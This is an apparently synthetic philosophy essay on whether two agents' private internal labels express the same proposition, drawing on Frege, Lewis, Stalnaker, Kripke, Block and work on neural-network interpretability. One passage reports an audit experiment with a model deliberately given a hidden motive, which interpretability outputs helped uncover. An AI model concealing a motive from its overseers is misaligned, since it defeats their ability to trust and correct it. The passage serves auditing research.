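# When two agents' internal representations express the same proposition, and how to test it

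## What is being compared: representations, propositions and private labels

Two people can say the same thing in different words. A German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" have both said that snow is white. Philosophers call what they both said a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence or belief puts forward, and it can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* starts from this truism and adds that people also believe, doubt and know propositions. We can therefore ask whether an internal state of one agent expresses the same proposition as an internal state of another. This is harder than comparing the German and English sentences, because there may be no public words to compare, only internal states whose form differs from agent to agent.

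Two agents, Ada and Ben, look into boxes and record what they find. Ada counts the sides of any closed, straight-sided figure and stores the label K7 if there are three. Ben counts the corners and stores M2 if there are three. Both look into box 2, which contains a triangle cut from card. Ada now has a state that amounts to "box 2 holds a K7", and Ben has one that amounts to "box 2 holds an M2". Do these two states express the same proposition?

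There is a good case that K7 and M2 express the same proposition. A closed straight-sided figure has three sides if and only if it has three corners, so K7 and M2 are coextensive, meaning they apply to exactly the same things. They are also necessarily coextensive, since this holds in every possible case and not just for the boxes that Ada and Ben happen to open. The case against starts from the fact that Ada counts sides and Ben counts corners. An open zigzag of four straight pieces has three corners, so Ben's counter would respond to it and Ada's would not. Their labels apply to the same things only because the figures must be closed.

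In 1982 the philosopher Elliott Sober based an argument on a very similar device, which Marshall (2022) reconstructs in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*. A piece of wire goes through two detectors in a row, the first of which lets through only closed straight-sided figures and the second only things with three angles. Sober held that a wire comes out because it is a closed figure with three angles, and not because it is a closed figure with three sides. If the two properties differ in what they cause, they are distinct. Marshall thinks the argument fails. Once the wire has reached the second detector, its being closed no longer makes a difference, and it comes out simply because it has three angles. If the wire had not been a closed three-angled figure when it entered the machine, it would not have come out, but the same is true of being a closed three-sided figure, so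 this popular test for causes cannot separate the two properties. Marshall's reply seems right as far as it goes. The machine shows that one of Ben's parts is sensitive to corners, but it would take a further argument to show that his finished label stands for a different property from Ada's.

### Vehicle, concept, proposition, attitude

K7 and M2 are obviously different vehicles. A vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, such as a mark on paper or a pattern of activity. The dispute is about their content, which is what a vehicle stands for or how it represents the world as being. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, urge this distinction on researchers who study the inner workings of trained neural networks, because those researchers use the word "feature" for both. The essay *What the hell is a representation,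 anyway?* gives examples from a well-known 2020 paper, in which features are sometimes parts of a network that weights connect and sometimes properties of a picture, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers. The ambiguity is serious for anyone comparing two networks, because "both networks have this feature" could mean that similar patterns of activity occur in both or that both detect whiskers, and neither claim implies the other.

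K7 is also only part of a thought. It stands for triangles, so it is neither true nor false by itself. Such reusable parts are concepts, and a private label is an internal vehicle for a concept, in a form specific to one agent. To represent something true or false, Ada has to combine K7 with something that stands for box 2. The difference matters because, as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

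A proposition also doesn't determine an agent's attitude toward it. Ada may believe that box 2 holds a K7 while Ben wants it to hold an M2. If K7 and M2 have the same content, Ada and Ben share a proposition but differ in attitude. Believing, wanting, supposing and fearing are all propositional attitudes, a term that Crawford (2005), in *Propositions*, traces to Bertrand Russell in 1903. Some attitudes come in degrees, as when someone is 25% confident of rain. An attitude can also be dormant. For example, a sleeper still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, active attitudes would be found in the momentary activity and dormant ones in the weights, the connection strengths set by training.

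### Three accounts of what a proposition is

Whether they do share a proposition depends partly on what propositions are. The simplest theory in Crawford's survey identifies a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true. Ada's thought is then

A = {w : in w, box 2 holds a closed straight-sided figure with three sides}

and Ben's thought, B, is the same set with "corners" in place of "sides". Any situation in A is in B and the reverse, so A = B, and there is one proposition. These situations are the thought's truth conditions, and on this account a proposition is nothing more. The price is that all truths that could not have been false become a single proposition, the set of every possible situation. Someone who believes that 5 + 5 = 10 would thereby believe that arithmetic is incomplete (Kurt Gödel's theorem that no workable set of axioms captures all its truths),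 which, as Crawford notes, few people are willing to accept.

Most philosophers therefore give propositions parts. In the version that descends from Russell, the parts are the objects, properties and relations that the thought is about. The proposition that Maggie is cooking is the ordered pair ⟨Maggie, cooking⟩. Ada's thought becomes ⟨box 2, holding a three-sided closed figure⟩ and Ben's becomes ⟨box 2, holding a three-cornered closed figure⟩. Sober and Marshall disagree about whether the second members of these pairs differ, and so about whether the pairs do. On what Marshall calls the modal theory, necessarily coextensive properties are the same property, so the pairs are the same. If properties have parts, with sides in one and corners in the other, the pairs differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), David Lewis, who did much of his work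 with sets of possible situations, conjectured an account of this second kind to distinguish "triangular" from "trilateral". Marshall objects that we can't simply assume such an account. A picture of a closed wire figure with three sides is also a picture of one with three angles, and it is not obvious that facts are structured like sentences rather than pictures.

The version that descends from the logician Gottlob Frege builds propositions out of ways of thinking about things. It is motivated by cases like that of George Eliot, who was Mary Ann Evans. A reader could believe that George Eliot was a novelist without believing that Mary Ann Evans was. Russell's followers count one proposition here because there is one woman, while Frege's count two because there are two ways of thinking of her. Counting sides and counting corners look like two ways of thinking of the same figures, so on Frege's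 version Ada and Ben would have different propositions. The difficulty is deciding how finely to distinguish ways of thinking. Crawford observes that a person can believe that lawyers are wealthy and doubt that attorneys are, although the words are synonyms, and that every attempt to say what ways of thinking are has met sustained criticism. If every quirk of an agent's processing counted, no two agents would ever share a thought. The entry on hyperintensionality in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about language. If contents were as fine-grained as the sentences that express them, propositions could not be what different sentences have in common, which was one purpose of having them.

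Crawford suggests treating all three theories as ways of modelling propositions, not as claims about what propositions are, partly because nothing decides whether the proposition that Maggie is cooking is ⟨Maggie, cooking⟩ or ⟨cooking, Maggie⟩. That seems sensible, but we still have to decide whether to model Ada's and Ben's thoughts as one proposition or two. Translating both thoughts into English does not settle this, because the same word can have different meanings. Pruss (2020) points out that "triangle" can mean a three-sided polygon or a three-angled one, and every possible figure that fits one meaning also fits the other.

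### Representations in a neural network

Ada and Ben could be neural networks, whose insides researchers can record and alter far more completely than a brain. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations. A list of numbers is a vector, or a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, so a private label might be one entry (a single artificial neuron) or a direction in the space. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) records both uses of "feature". A common assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each active concept contributes a vector of its own and the activation is their sum. In the notation of *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026),

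h = emb(C₁) + emb(C₂) + … + emb(Cₙ)

where h is the activation vector and emb(C) is the vector for concept C. K7 would be Ada's vector for triangles and M2 would be Ben's, and the numbers in one need bear no resemblance to the numbers in the other. A bare sum also has a gap. Add up vectors for box 2, triangle, box 3 and square, and the total is the same whichever shape is in whichever box. To carry a proposition, the network must somehow also mark what goes with what.

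Researchers look for such vectors with two main tools. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry stands for one thing. Chalmers describes a sparse autoencoder for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that has 34 million entries, about 100 of which are active at a time. One entry responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that there are other ways to divide up the activity, and researchers' own choices affect how coarse or fine the entries are. So it can be unclear what one network's labels are, even before anyone tries to match them with another's.

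### Logging thoughts

Chalmers wants interpretability to go beyond lists of concepts and explain a system through its attitudes to propositions. He calls this propositional interpretability. His test case is "thought logging", in which a program takes the full computational facts about an AI system and relevant facts about its surroundings, and records what the system believes, wants and supposes over time. His sample log for a chess player contains the goal of winning, a judgement at 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Since a system may have infinitely many dormant beliefs, a real log would have to be limited to the active or most important ones.

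Filling in such a log requires rules for assigning content to states. Chalmers finds two principles behind many theories of content, one based on a state's causes and the other on its effects. The information principle is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, which roughly means whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, for instance during training. The use principle is that a state represents X when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X.

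The information principle cannot determine whether Ada's K7 represents three-sided or three-cornered figures. K7 occurs when a closed figure with three sides is in view, and every such figure also has three corners, so correlation cannot distinguish the two. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says that a theory of content must explain how a state represents one definite thing when it is statistically related to many. It recommends looking at the downstream processes that use the state, which may help here. Suppose Ada goes straight from K7 to "this needs three strips of edging", while Ben has to work that out from M2. Their uses differ a little, and we need a standard for how much they can differ before K7 and M2 no longer express the same proposition. Chalmers does not expect either principle to suffice alone. Information works well for perception but badly for concepts such as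 addition or democracy, while use handles abstract concepts better but often leaves the content undetermined.

Existing methods already combine evidence of information with evidence of use. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* takes as a case study a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Probes of the model's internal activity then identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, which is evidence that the activity carries information about the board. Evidence that the model uses this information came from interventions, which deliberately change an internal state to see what else changes. Chalmers reports that when researchers changed the activity for a black tile on square e4 to the activity for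 a white one, the model's moves suited a board with a white tile there. Probes and interventions together make a much stronger case than probes alone, since a probe can pick up correlations that the model never uses.

Even a perfect record of causes and effects, however, would not settle what to write in the log. Chalmers takes the format for the entries from Lewis. In each entry, the engineer records that the subject believes or desires, to some degree and at some time, the proposition that a certain sentence expresses. This equates the content of an internal state with the content of a sentence, so the engineer needs a standard for when contents are the same before writing any entries. Writing "believes that box 2 holds a triangle" in both Ada's log and Ben's treats K7 and M2 as expressing the same proposition. Writing "three-sided" in one log and "three-cornered" in the other treats them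 as expressing different propositions, or at least leaves open whether they express the same one.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes probably the nearest thing yet to a thought log, and the same need arises there. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a passage of English, another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation resembles the original. The passages carry real information. In a test with a model that Anthropic had given a hidden motive, auditors who had the passages found the motive 12–15% of the time, against less than 3% without them. The passages can also be wrong, and sometimes describe details that were never in the text the model read. But the training score measures how well the English recovers the vehicle, so if "three-sided" and "three-cornered" allowed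 equally good reconstructions of K7, the score would give no reason to prefer either. Anthropic's researchers prudently read the passages for general themes rather than single claims, but themes are too coarse to capture the difference between Ada and Ben.

There are four competing views of when two states express the same proposition. On the first, they do if they are true in the same possible situations, so Ada and Ben agree. On the second, their cognitive roles must also match, which means matching in what causes each state, what the agent can infer from it and what it makes the agent do. On the third, a concept's content comes from its position among the agent's other concepts, so K7 and M2 match if they occupy corresponding places in the two systems. On the fourth, sameness is relative to a scheme of translation between the agents, and K7 and M2 match under some acceptable schemes but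 perhaps not under others.

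## The view that the same truth conditions are enough

The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker popularized the view that two thoughts have the same content if they are true in exactly the same possible situations, whatever else differs between the agents. Ada's and Ben's thoughts about box 2 are true in exactly the same situations, so by this standard Ada and Ben share a proposition.

The best argument that the same truth conditions are enough comes from how beliefs and desires explain action. Chalmers cites a principle on which a system desires p, roughly, when it acts in ways that will bring about p if its beliefs are true. Suppose Ada wants a three-sided closed figure in box 2. Anything she does to put one there also puts a three-cornered closed figure there, whatever the situation, so on this principle she has both desires or neither. The same goes for any two propositions that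 are true in the same situations. Stalnaker thought of belief and desire in this way, as states that explain how agents choose among possible outcomes, and on that view a finer distinction between propositions would add nothing to the explanation. The argument is strong when applied to agents who immediately see everything that follows from their beliefs, but weaker for other agents.

Marshall also points out that the view is simple to state and needs fewer facts and properties than its rivals. For example, "The wire is self-identical" and "The wire is identical to the wire" seem to state one fact, but they state two if facts have parts the way sentences do. *Whats structure got to do with it* (2023) has a similar example, in which everything is red, yellow or green and also square, circular or triangular. An agent with labels only for "grellow" (yellow or green) and "circtangular" (circular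 or triangular) can still represent a thing as red and square, by representing it as not (grellow or circtangular). The paper counts these as two ways to express the same proposition, provided we ignore how much more complicated one of them is to think.

This makes content easy to share. Ada and Ben need not have the same vocabulary or agree about much else. If Ada believes that triangles bring bad luck and that someone has poisoned the card, and Ben believes neither, their thoughts about box 2 are still true in exactly the same situations. A child who has just learned to count corners can have the same thought about box 2 as a professor of geometry. If Ben later changes his mind about box 2, he rejects what Ada believes, so they disagree. That would be hard to explain if every difference in their other beliefs changed what the thought was.

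### How a label gets its truth conditions

The criterion compares truth conditions but doesn't explain how an internal state comes to have them, for example, why K7 stands for triangles rather than squares. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed an explanation based on information. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise him, a state carries the information that p if, given the state and suitable background conditions, p has a probability of 1. A state therefore can't carry the information that p when p is false. To allow for false beliefs, Dretske held that a mental state represents p if it carried the information that p at the end of the period in which the agent learned to use it. If K7 occurred only with triangles by the time Ada finished learning, it stands for triangles, even if she later stores it for a badly lit square.

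Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, took a causal approach, in which a label stands for whatever typically causes it. This approach also has trouble accounting for mistakes, as Birch shows in *Propositional content in signalling systems* with the example of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. A vervet sometimes gives the leopard call when it sees a cheetah. If everything that causes the call belongs to its content, the call means "leopard or cheetah" and the monkey has made no mistake. Fodor answered that cheetahs set off the call only because leopards do, whereas leopards would set it off even if cheetahs didn't. Birch observes that three decades of work on the problem have produced no widely accepted solution.

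Whatever the right repair is, theories of this kind suit Stalnaker and Lewis. On these theories, K7 can represent triangles whatever it looks like and whatever else Ada believes, as long as it has the right connection to triangles. Correlation cannot distinguish three-sided closed figures from three-cornered ones, which is a serious gap for anyone who thinks these are different contents. It is not a problem for Stalnaker and Lewis, because they hold that both labels stand for the same property.

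### Skyrms's measure

The philosopher Brian Skyrms turned the informational idea into a measure that we can apply to Ada and Ben. He used a game that Lewis devised in 1969, in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and acts on it. A private label fits this game if we treat it as a message from one part of an agent to another. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, similarly suggests treating memory as a message from a present self to a future one.

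Let P(S) be the probability of a state S before the signal and P(S | σ) its probability given the signal σ. The informational content of σ is then a list, or vector, with one entry for each state:

I(σ) = ⟨log₂[P(S₁ | σ)/P(S₁)], log₂[P(S₂ | σ)/P(S₂)], …⟩

An entry is positive if the signal makes that state more likely, negative if it makes it less likely, and zero if it leaves the probability alone. Suppose box 2 is equally likely to hold a triangle, a square, a pentagon or a hexagon, so each has a probability of ¼. Ada stores K7 for triangles and for nothing else, so given K7 the probability of a triangle is 1 and the entry is log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = log₂ 4 = 2. The other three probabilities fall to zero, which Skyrms writes as minus infinity. Therefore

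I(K7) = ⟨2, −∞, −∞, −∞⟩.

Ben stores M2 for triangles and nothing else, and the same arithmetic gives I(M2) = ⟨2, −∞, −∞, −∞⟩. The signals differ, but their informational content is identical. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) explains that the vector depends only on how likely the states were beforehand and on the sender's rule for choosing signals. The receiver's response doesn't affect it, so the vector would be the same even if Ben responded to every signal with the worst possible act.

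The measure also covers signals that leave more than one shape possible. If, in poor light, M2 leaves a 50% chance of a triangle, 30% of a square and 10% each of a pentagon and a hexagon, its vector is about ⟨1, 0.26, −1.32, −1.32⟩. For Skyrms, a signal has propositional content only if it rules out at least one state, and the content is that one of the remaining states obtains. M2 rules out none here, so it has no propositional content. A signal that leaves a 60% chance of a triangle and 40% of a square has the vector ⟨1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞⟩ and the propositional content "triangle or square". If the chances are 50% each, the vector is ⟨1, 1, −∞, −∞⟩ but the propositional content is the same. Two signals can therefore share a proposition and still differ in informational content, which *The flow of information in signaling games* presents as a generalisation of propositional content.

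The vector also depends on what was likely beforehand, which is a drawback. If half the boxes that Ada meets hold triangles, her K7 gets log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 where Ben's M2 gets 2, although each settles that box 2 holds a triangle. Godfrey-Smith objects that the content of a signal should be how the world probably is, not how far the probabilities have moved, because a receiver only needs to know how the world probably is to decide what to do. Shea and colleagues therefore list the probabilities that hold given the signal, which makes both vectors ⟨1, 0, 0, 0⟩. Their version is clearly better for comparing agents with different histories.

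Neither version allows for error. Birch gives a short proof for Skyrms's version. K7 can be false of a box that holds a square only if K7 rules out squares, which requires P(square | K7) = 0. Skyrms identifies these probabilities with frequencies, so Ada must never store K7 for a square. Once she does, the content of K7 becomes "triangle or square", which is true of the box.

To fix this, Birch looks at what the signal would indicate in the nearest stable arrangement in which every state has its own signal. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, accept that content and information can differ, and take the content from situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. They argue that "wolf" does not get its meaning from the boy who cried it falsely, however often he did so. Shea and colleagues define a second kind of content, which depends on the states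 that help explain why sender and receiver keep using the signal as they do.

These proposals give the same result for Ada and Ben if each label has a stable and useful connection to triangles, but they differ in some messier cases. Skyrms and Barrett describe a sender who uses signal 1 for states 1 and 2, and either signal 2 or signal 3 for state 3. Birch's rule can imply that signal 2 means state 2, although the sender never uses it for that state. The other two proposals imply that it means state 3. So two researchers with the same complete record of a label's use could assign it different truth conditions, and then disagree about whether another agent's label matches it.

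### Twin Earth

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that H₂O is replaced by XYZ, a different substance that looks the same. An Earthling's word "water" refers to H₂O, while her double's refers to XYZ. When each of them thinks that there is water in the ocean, their thoughts are true in different situations, even though the two are internally alike. The lesson drawn from this case is externalism, the view that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Chalmers reports that most popular theories of mental content are now externalist.

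Putnam's story is consistent with the possible-situations criterion, which implies, as he wanted, that the contents differ because their truth conditions differ. But the story shows that examining an agent's internal states may not be enough to apply the criterion. Suppose two copies of Ada's network are in different warehouses, each facing its own box 2. Every activation could be the same in both copies even if one box holds a triangle and the other only seems to because of a trick of the light. One copy would be right and the other wrong, and no probe of their activations could show which.

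Chalmers has two main replies. An interpreter could take facts about the environment into account, though it isn't obvious in advance how to specify them, and some may be unknown. Or an interpreter could settle for narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. Chalmers holds that every mental state has both narrow content and wide content, which depends on the environment, and that narrow content may be enough for many of the purposes of interpretability. As a compromise, an interpreter can usually replace "water", for example, with "the clear liquid around here" without losing much explanatory power.

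That seems right for predicting behaviour, since a thirsty Earthling and her thirsty double will both go to the tap. But two agents can share narrow content without sharing a proposition. "Around here" refers to a different place for each of them. If Earth's ocean dried up and Twin Earth's did not, the Earthling's thought would be false and her double's true, and a single proposition cannot be both true and false in the same situation. Matching internals can guarantee the same narrow content, but narrow content alone does not determine whether a thought is true.

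### Necessary truths

On this view, all necessary truths are the same proposition. *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions* (Speaks 2007) shows that the view also implies that anyone who believes a proposition believes everything that follows necessarily from it. Suppose that Q follows necessarily from P. Then P and "P and Q" are true in exactly the same situations, so they are the same proposition, and anyone who believes P believes "P and Q". Someone who believes a conjunction believes each part of it, so anyone who believes P also believes Q. Since a necessary truth follows from anything, an agent with even one belief believes every mathematical truth. And since everything follows from a necessary falsehood, anyone with a false mathematical belief would believe everything, so the view implies that nobody has ever held one.

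Stalnaker accepts that anyone who has beliefs believes the one necessary proposition. But he argues that a sentence such as "Ada believes that arithmetic is incomplete" sometimes attributes a belief about words instead, namely that the sentence "Arithmetic is incomplete" is true. This is not a necessary truth, because the words could have meant something else.

The reply works well in some cases. In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker discusses a version of Frege's puzzle in which O'Leary doubts that Hesperus is Phosphorus, although both are names for Venus. Stalnaker asks what O'Leary thinks the world might be like. Plausibly, O'Leary thinks that one body might appear in the evening and a different one in the morning, and that people might call the first "Hesperus" and the second "Phosphorus". That situation is possible, and O'Leary's evidence does not rule it out.

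Mathematical beliefs are harder for this view to explain. Speaks considers someone who does not believe Fermat's last theorem, which implies, for example, that no positive cube is the sum of two others. On Stalnaker's reading, she lacks the belief that the sentence stating the theorem is true. But suppose she knows what the sentence means. The theorem holds in every possible situation, so the sentence is true in every situation where it has that meaning. By the argument above, if she believes the sentence has that meaning, she also believes it is true, which is the result Stalnaker wanted to avoid. Stalnaker also suggested that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments and often fail to combine them. This helps if she knows what each word means but has not put the meanings together, but not if she has a single belief about what the whole sentence means.

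Moving to beliefs about words creates a further problem for private labels. Suppose Ada works out that the angles of every K7 add up to two right angles. She has no public sentence for this, so the contingent fact she learns would have to be about her own internal formula, which contains K7. When Ben makes the same discovery, he would learn a different fact, about a formula that contains M2. Ada and Ben could share a thought so easily because private labels were not supposed to be part of its content, but this reply makes them part of it again.

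### Storing "p or q"

Chalmers remarks that a system that believes p arguably also has a dormant belief in "p or q", for any q. An objection is that this lumps together networks that work differently. Let p be that box 2 holds a triangle and q that it holds a square. One network stores only p. When asked whether p or q, it looks up p and infers the answer using general machinery for logic. Another network stores both p and a separate entry for "p or q", which it looks up directly. Both answer yes, and logs of their beliefs could be identical. If both then come to believe that box 2 does not hold a triangle, the network with the separate entry may keep that entry and conclude that the box holds a square. The other network has no reason to conclude this.

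Stalnaker and Lewis can reasonably answer that this is not a difference of content. Before the correction, both networks represented the same situations as possible. They differ in which situations they would represent as possible after giving up p: one network would include only those with a square in box 2, and the other would include all those without a triangle. We can describe this difference by ranking sets of situations by plausibility for each network, so it gives us no reason to divide propositions more finely.

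This view has more trouble explaining differences in effort. Some consequences of p, unlike "p or q", take a thousand steps to derive. A network that stores such a consequence can answer at once, while a network that has to derive it may run out of time or make a mistake. No ranking of situations captures this difference, because the consequence is true wherever p is. We could credit a network with a dormant belief only if the effort needed to retrieve or derive it is below some limit. But someone who identifies propositions with sets of situations cannot simply add this rule, since on that view anyone who believes p already believes everything that follows from it. The defender can still insist that the networks differ only in their access to a shared content, but would then also have to say that a mathematician gains access from a proof, not a new belief about numbers.

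Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. Rome has other towers, so this failure proves little alone, but Chalmers reports that such edits are generally fragile and depend on how the prompt is worded. Predicting what such a model will do therefore requires knowing which wordings make it use the altered belief, and the set of situations in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome does not contain that information.

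## The view that the role in reasoning must match

A stricter standard for sameness of content, which goes back to Gottlob Frege, depends on what a thinker can accept without being irrational. An astronomer who hasn't learned that Hesperus and Phosphorus are one planet can believe that Hesperus is bright and doubt that Phosphorus is, without making a mistake in logic. So on Frege's view she has two thoughts, even if they are true in exactly the same situations. Onofri (2017), in *The Publicity of Thought*, states the test for a single person. The person has two different thoughts if she can rationally believe that a thing has some property when she thinks of it in one way, and at the same time believe that it lacks the property when she thinks of it in another way.

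Suppose Ada acquires a corner counter like Ben's, which stores the label Q4. She records that box 2 holds a K7 but leaves open whether it holds a Q4, because she has never worked out that a closed straight-sided figure has as many corners as sides. By Frege's test, she has two different thoughts about box 2. The test works here because both thoughts belong to Ada, who applies the same evidence and standards of reasoning to each. If she accepts one and doubts the other, the difference must lie in the thoughts themselves.

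This no longer holds between Ada and Ben. If Ada accepts her K7 thought while Ben doubts his M2 thought, Ben may just not have looked in the box. We could ask whether Ada, with her new counter Q4, would accept one thought and doubt the other. But her answer bears on Ben only if her Q4 has the same content as his M2, which is the kind of question we wanted the test to answer. The test also has to exclude people who don't understand what they are judging. Someone who knows no German may be unsure whether two synonymous German sentences are both true, but nobody would conclude that the sentences differ in meaning. It is hard to say what understanding is here without already having a notion of same content. In *Individuating Fregean sense*, Speaks (2020) argues that it is surprisingly difficult to find a reading of Frege's criterion that implies anything substantial about sameness of content.

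### Pierre in London

Reporting thoughts in our own words can be difficult even when they all belong to one person. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) imagines Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French, hears about a beautiful city called "Londres", and says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating between the two languages, and comes to say "London is not pretty". He doesn't realise that London is the city he heard about in France, so he doesn't take back what he said in French.

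The puzzle arises from two principles that we normally use without noticing: a normal speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to a sentence believes what it says, and a correct translation of a true sentence is true. By these principles, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty. Yet Pierre may be a leading logician, and logic alone could not show him his mistake. If we say instead that he has lost his old belief, we must say he changed his mind, although he stands by every French sentence he ever asserted. If we say he lacks the new belief, we deny him, because of his past in France, a belief that his neighbours hold on the same grounds. Kripke adds that an electric shock that erased Pierre's memories of France would then give him a new belief, which is absurd.

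Pierre's case can't be explained just by saying that he associates different descriptions with the two names, because he could associate the same ones. He might know "Londres" only as the capital of "Angleterre", where "le Palais de Buckingham" stands, and "London" only as the capital of England, where Buckingham Palace stands. He can still take them for two cities, as long as he also thinks there are two countries and two palaces. Kripke offers no solution, and says that cases like this put our practices of attributing belief under "the greatest possible strain, perhaps to the point of breakdown".

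His Hebrew example is perhaps more telling for comparing two agents. Hebrew has two names for Germany, roughly "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah", and a speaker could accept a sentence with one and reject the same sentence with the other. Both become "Germany" in English, so a translator who goes from Hebrew into English and back can swap one name for the other. If translation preserves truth, the swap never changes whether a sentence is true. So ordinary translation between people ignores a distinction that Frege's test draws within a person.

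According to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, David Lewis held that both reports about Pierre are true, but that Pierre believes neither the proposition expressed by "London is pretty" nor the one expressed by "London is not pretty". This solution would suit Lewis's view of propositions. If Lewis is right, an engineer could write a true entry in Pierre's thought log without recording which proposition he believes.

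Onofri examines a case by the philosopher Mark Crimmins in which the difficulty arises between two people. In a slightly simplified version, David Hume believes that Hume wrote the *Treatise*. A man called Heimson has heard of this book twice, once as a masterpiece and once as an unpopular work of scepticism, and thinks there are two books. He believes that Hume wrote each. Any reason for saying that Hume shares one of Heimson's beliefs seems to be an equally good reason for saying that he shares the other. But if Hume's belief is the same as both, they are the same as each other, and by Frege's test they are different. Crimmins concludes that people do not share beliefs at all. Onofri replies that we need to expect people to share a thought only when they communicate successfully, and that the conflict disappears if thoughts are the same or different because of how they are related to one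 another. If Hume says "Hume wrote the *Treatise*" with the book in his hand, and Heimson recognises it as the sceptical work, there is a reason to say that Hume shares Heimson's belief about the sceptical work. Ada and Ben have exchanged no messages, so there is no such reason for matching K7 with M2.

### Conceptual role semantics

Frege's test can indicate that two thoughts differ, but it does not explain what the difference is. Conceptual role semantics offers an explanation. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) defines it as the theory that the meaning of a representation is its role in the agent's cognitive life, for instance in perception, thought and decision-making. This role includes both what the representation does and what it would have done in other circumstances. It excludes effects unrelated to reasoning, such as any benefit that happy thoughts may have for the immune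 system.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes an internal symbol, "→", in the sentence "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". The symbol means "if … then" if it has the right effects. When the agent also has "FELIX IS A CAT", the sentence tends to make it write "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". When it has "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL", it tends to write "FELIX IS NOT A CAT". When the question comes up whether Felix is an animal, it tends to look for "FELIX IS A CAT". The shape of the symbol doesn't matter, so an agent with a squiggle in place of the arrow could mean the same thing by it, which makes the theory attractive for private labels.

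Block combines conceptual role with truth conditions. In his two-factor version, meaning has one component inside the head, which is conceptual role, and another that connects the representation to what it refers to. Gilbert Harman, another defender of the theory, prefers a single role that extends out of the head to the objects an agent perceives and acts on. Block suspects that the two versions differ only in wording, because the part of Harman's role that lies inside the body is the same as Block's conceptual role. On either version, two representations can have the same truth conditions and still differ in meaning.

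The best argument for including role in reasoning is that role explains action. If Ned Block believes what he would express by "I am in danger of being run over", he jumps out of the way. If he believes only what he would express by "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", and thinks he is Napoleon, he may stay where he is. Yet the two sentences are true in the same situations when Block is the speaker. Two people who each think "I am in danger" both jump, although their thoughts are about different people. Grouping these thoughts by conceptual role predicts who will jump, whereas grouping them by truth conditions does not.

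This is a good argument that a psychologist needs more than truth conditions. It is weaker when applied to Ada and Ben, because it doesn't show that role belongs to the proposition rather than just to the agent's way of storing it. Stalnaker and Lewis can accept that K7 and M2 affect behaviour differently and still say that both agents believe one proposition. Block's position allows this, because he doesn't insist that conceptual role is a kind of meaning and accepts calling it a determinant of meaning. He also grants that truth conditions are sometimes the better guide to behaviour. If Fred avoids open spaces however he thinks of them, we can predict that he will avoid Copley Square without knowing how he describes it to himself.

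### When are two roles the same?

Block calls this the crucial question for the theory, and he doesn't claim to have an answer. The philosopher Hartry Field had proposed one in 1977. On Field's definition, sentences A and B have the same role for an agent if and only if

P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C,

where P(A | C) is the agent's degree of belief in A given C. Let A be Ada's sentence "box 2 holds a K7", B her sentence "box 2 holds a Q4", and C the news that a reliable friend has counted three sides. Given C, she might be 99% confident of A but, since she doesn't know how sides and corners are related, only 50% confident of B. The roles differ, as Frege's test would lead us to expect. Once she has learned the geometry, the two numbers are equal.

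We need to know whose reasoning counts, because an ideal reasoner who was certain of all geometry from the start would never have had different probabilities. Block raises the choice between ideal and actual reasoning and leaves it open. The definition fits actual agents poorly, since Harman calculates that someone who updates on thirty pieces of evidence in this way needs about a billion conditional probabilities. But if we idealise, we lose some of the differences in behaviour that made role worth including.

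Field's definition also compares sentences within one agent. To extend it to Ada and Ben, we would have to pair each of her sentences C with one of his, which requires already knowing which of their sentences match. Describing a role by its labels doesn't help. We could distinguish Pierre's "Londres" from his "London" by saying that one is linked to "Angleterre" and the other to "England", even where the two patterns of links are otherwise alike. But if the identity of the labels is part of the role, representations in agents with different private labels can never have the same role. If it isn't, Pierre's two names may have practically the same role, although he can accept a sentence with one and reject it with the other. Block similarly says that telling "cat" from "dog" by the words alone could at best yield sameness of meaning within a person.

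### The charge of holism

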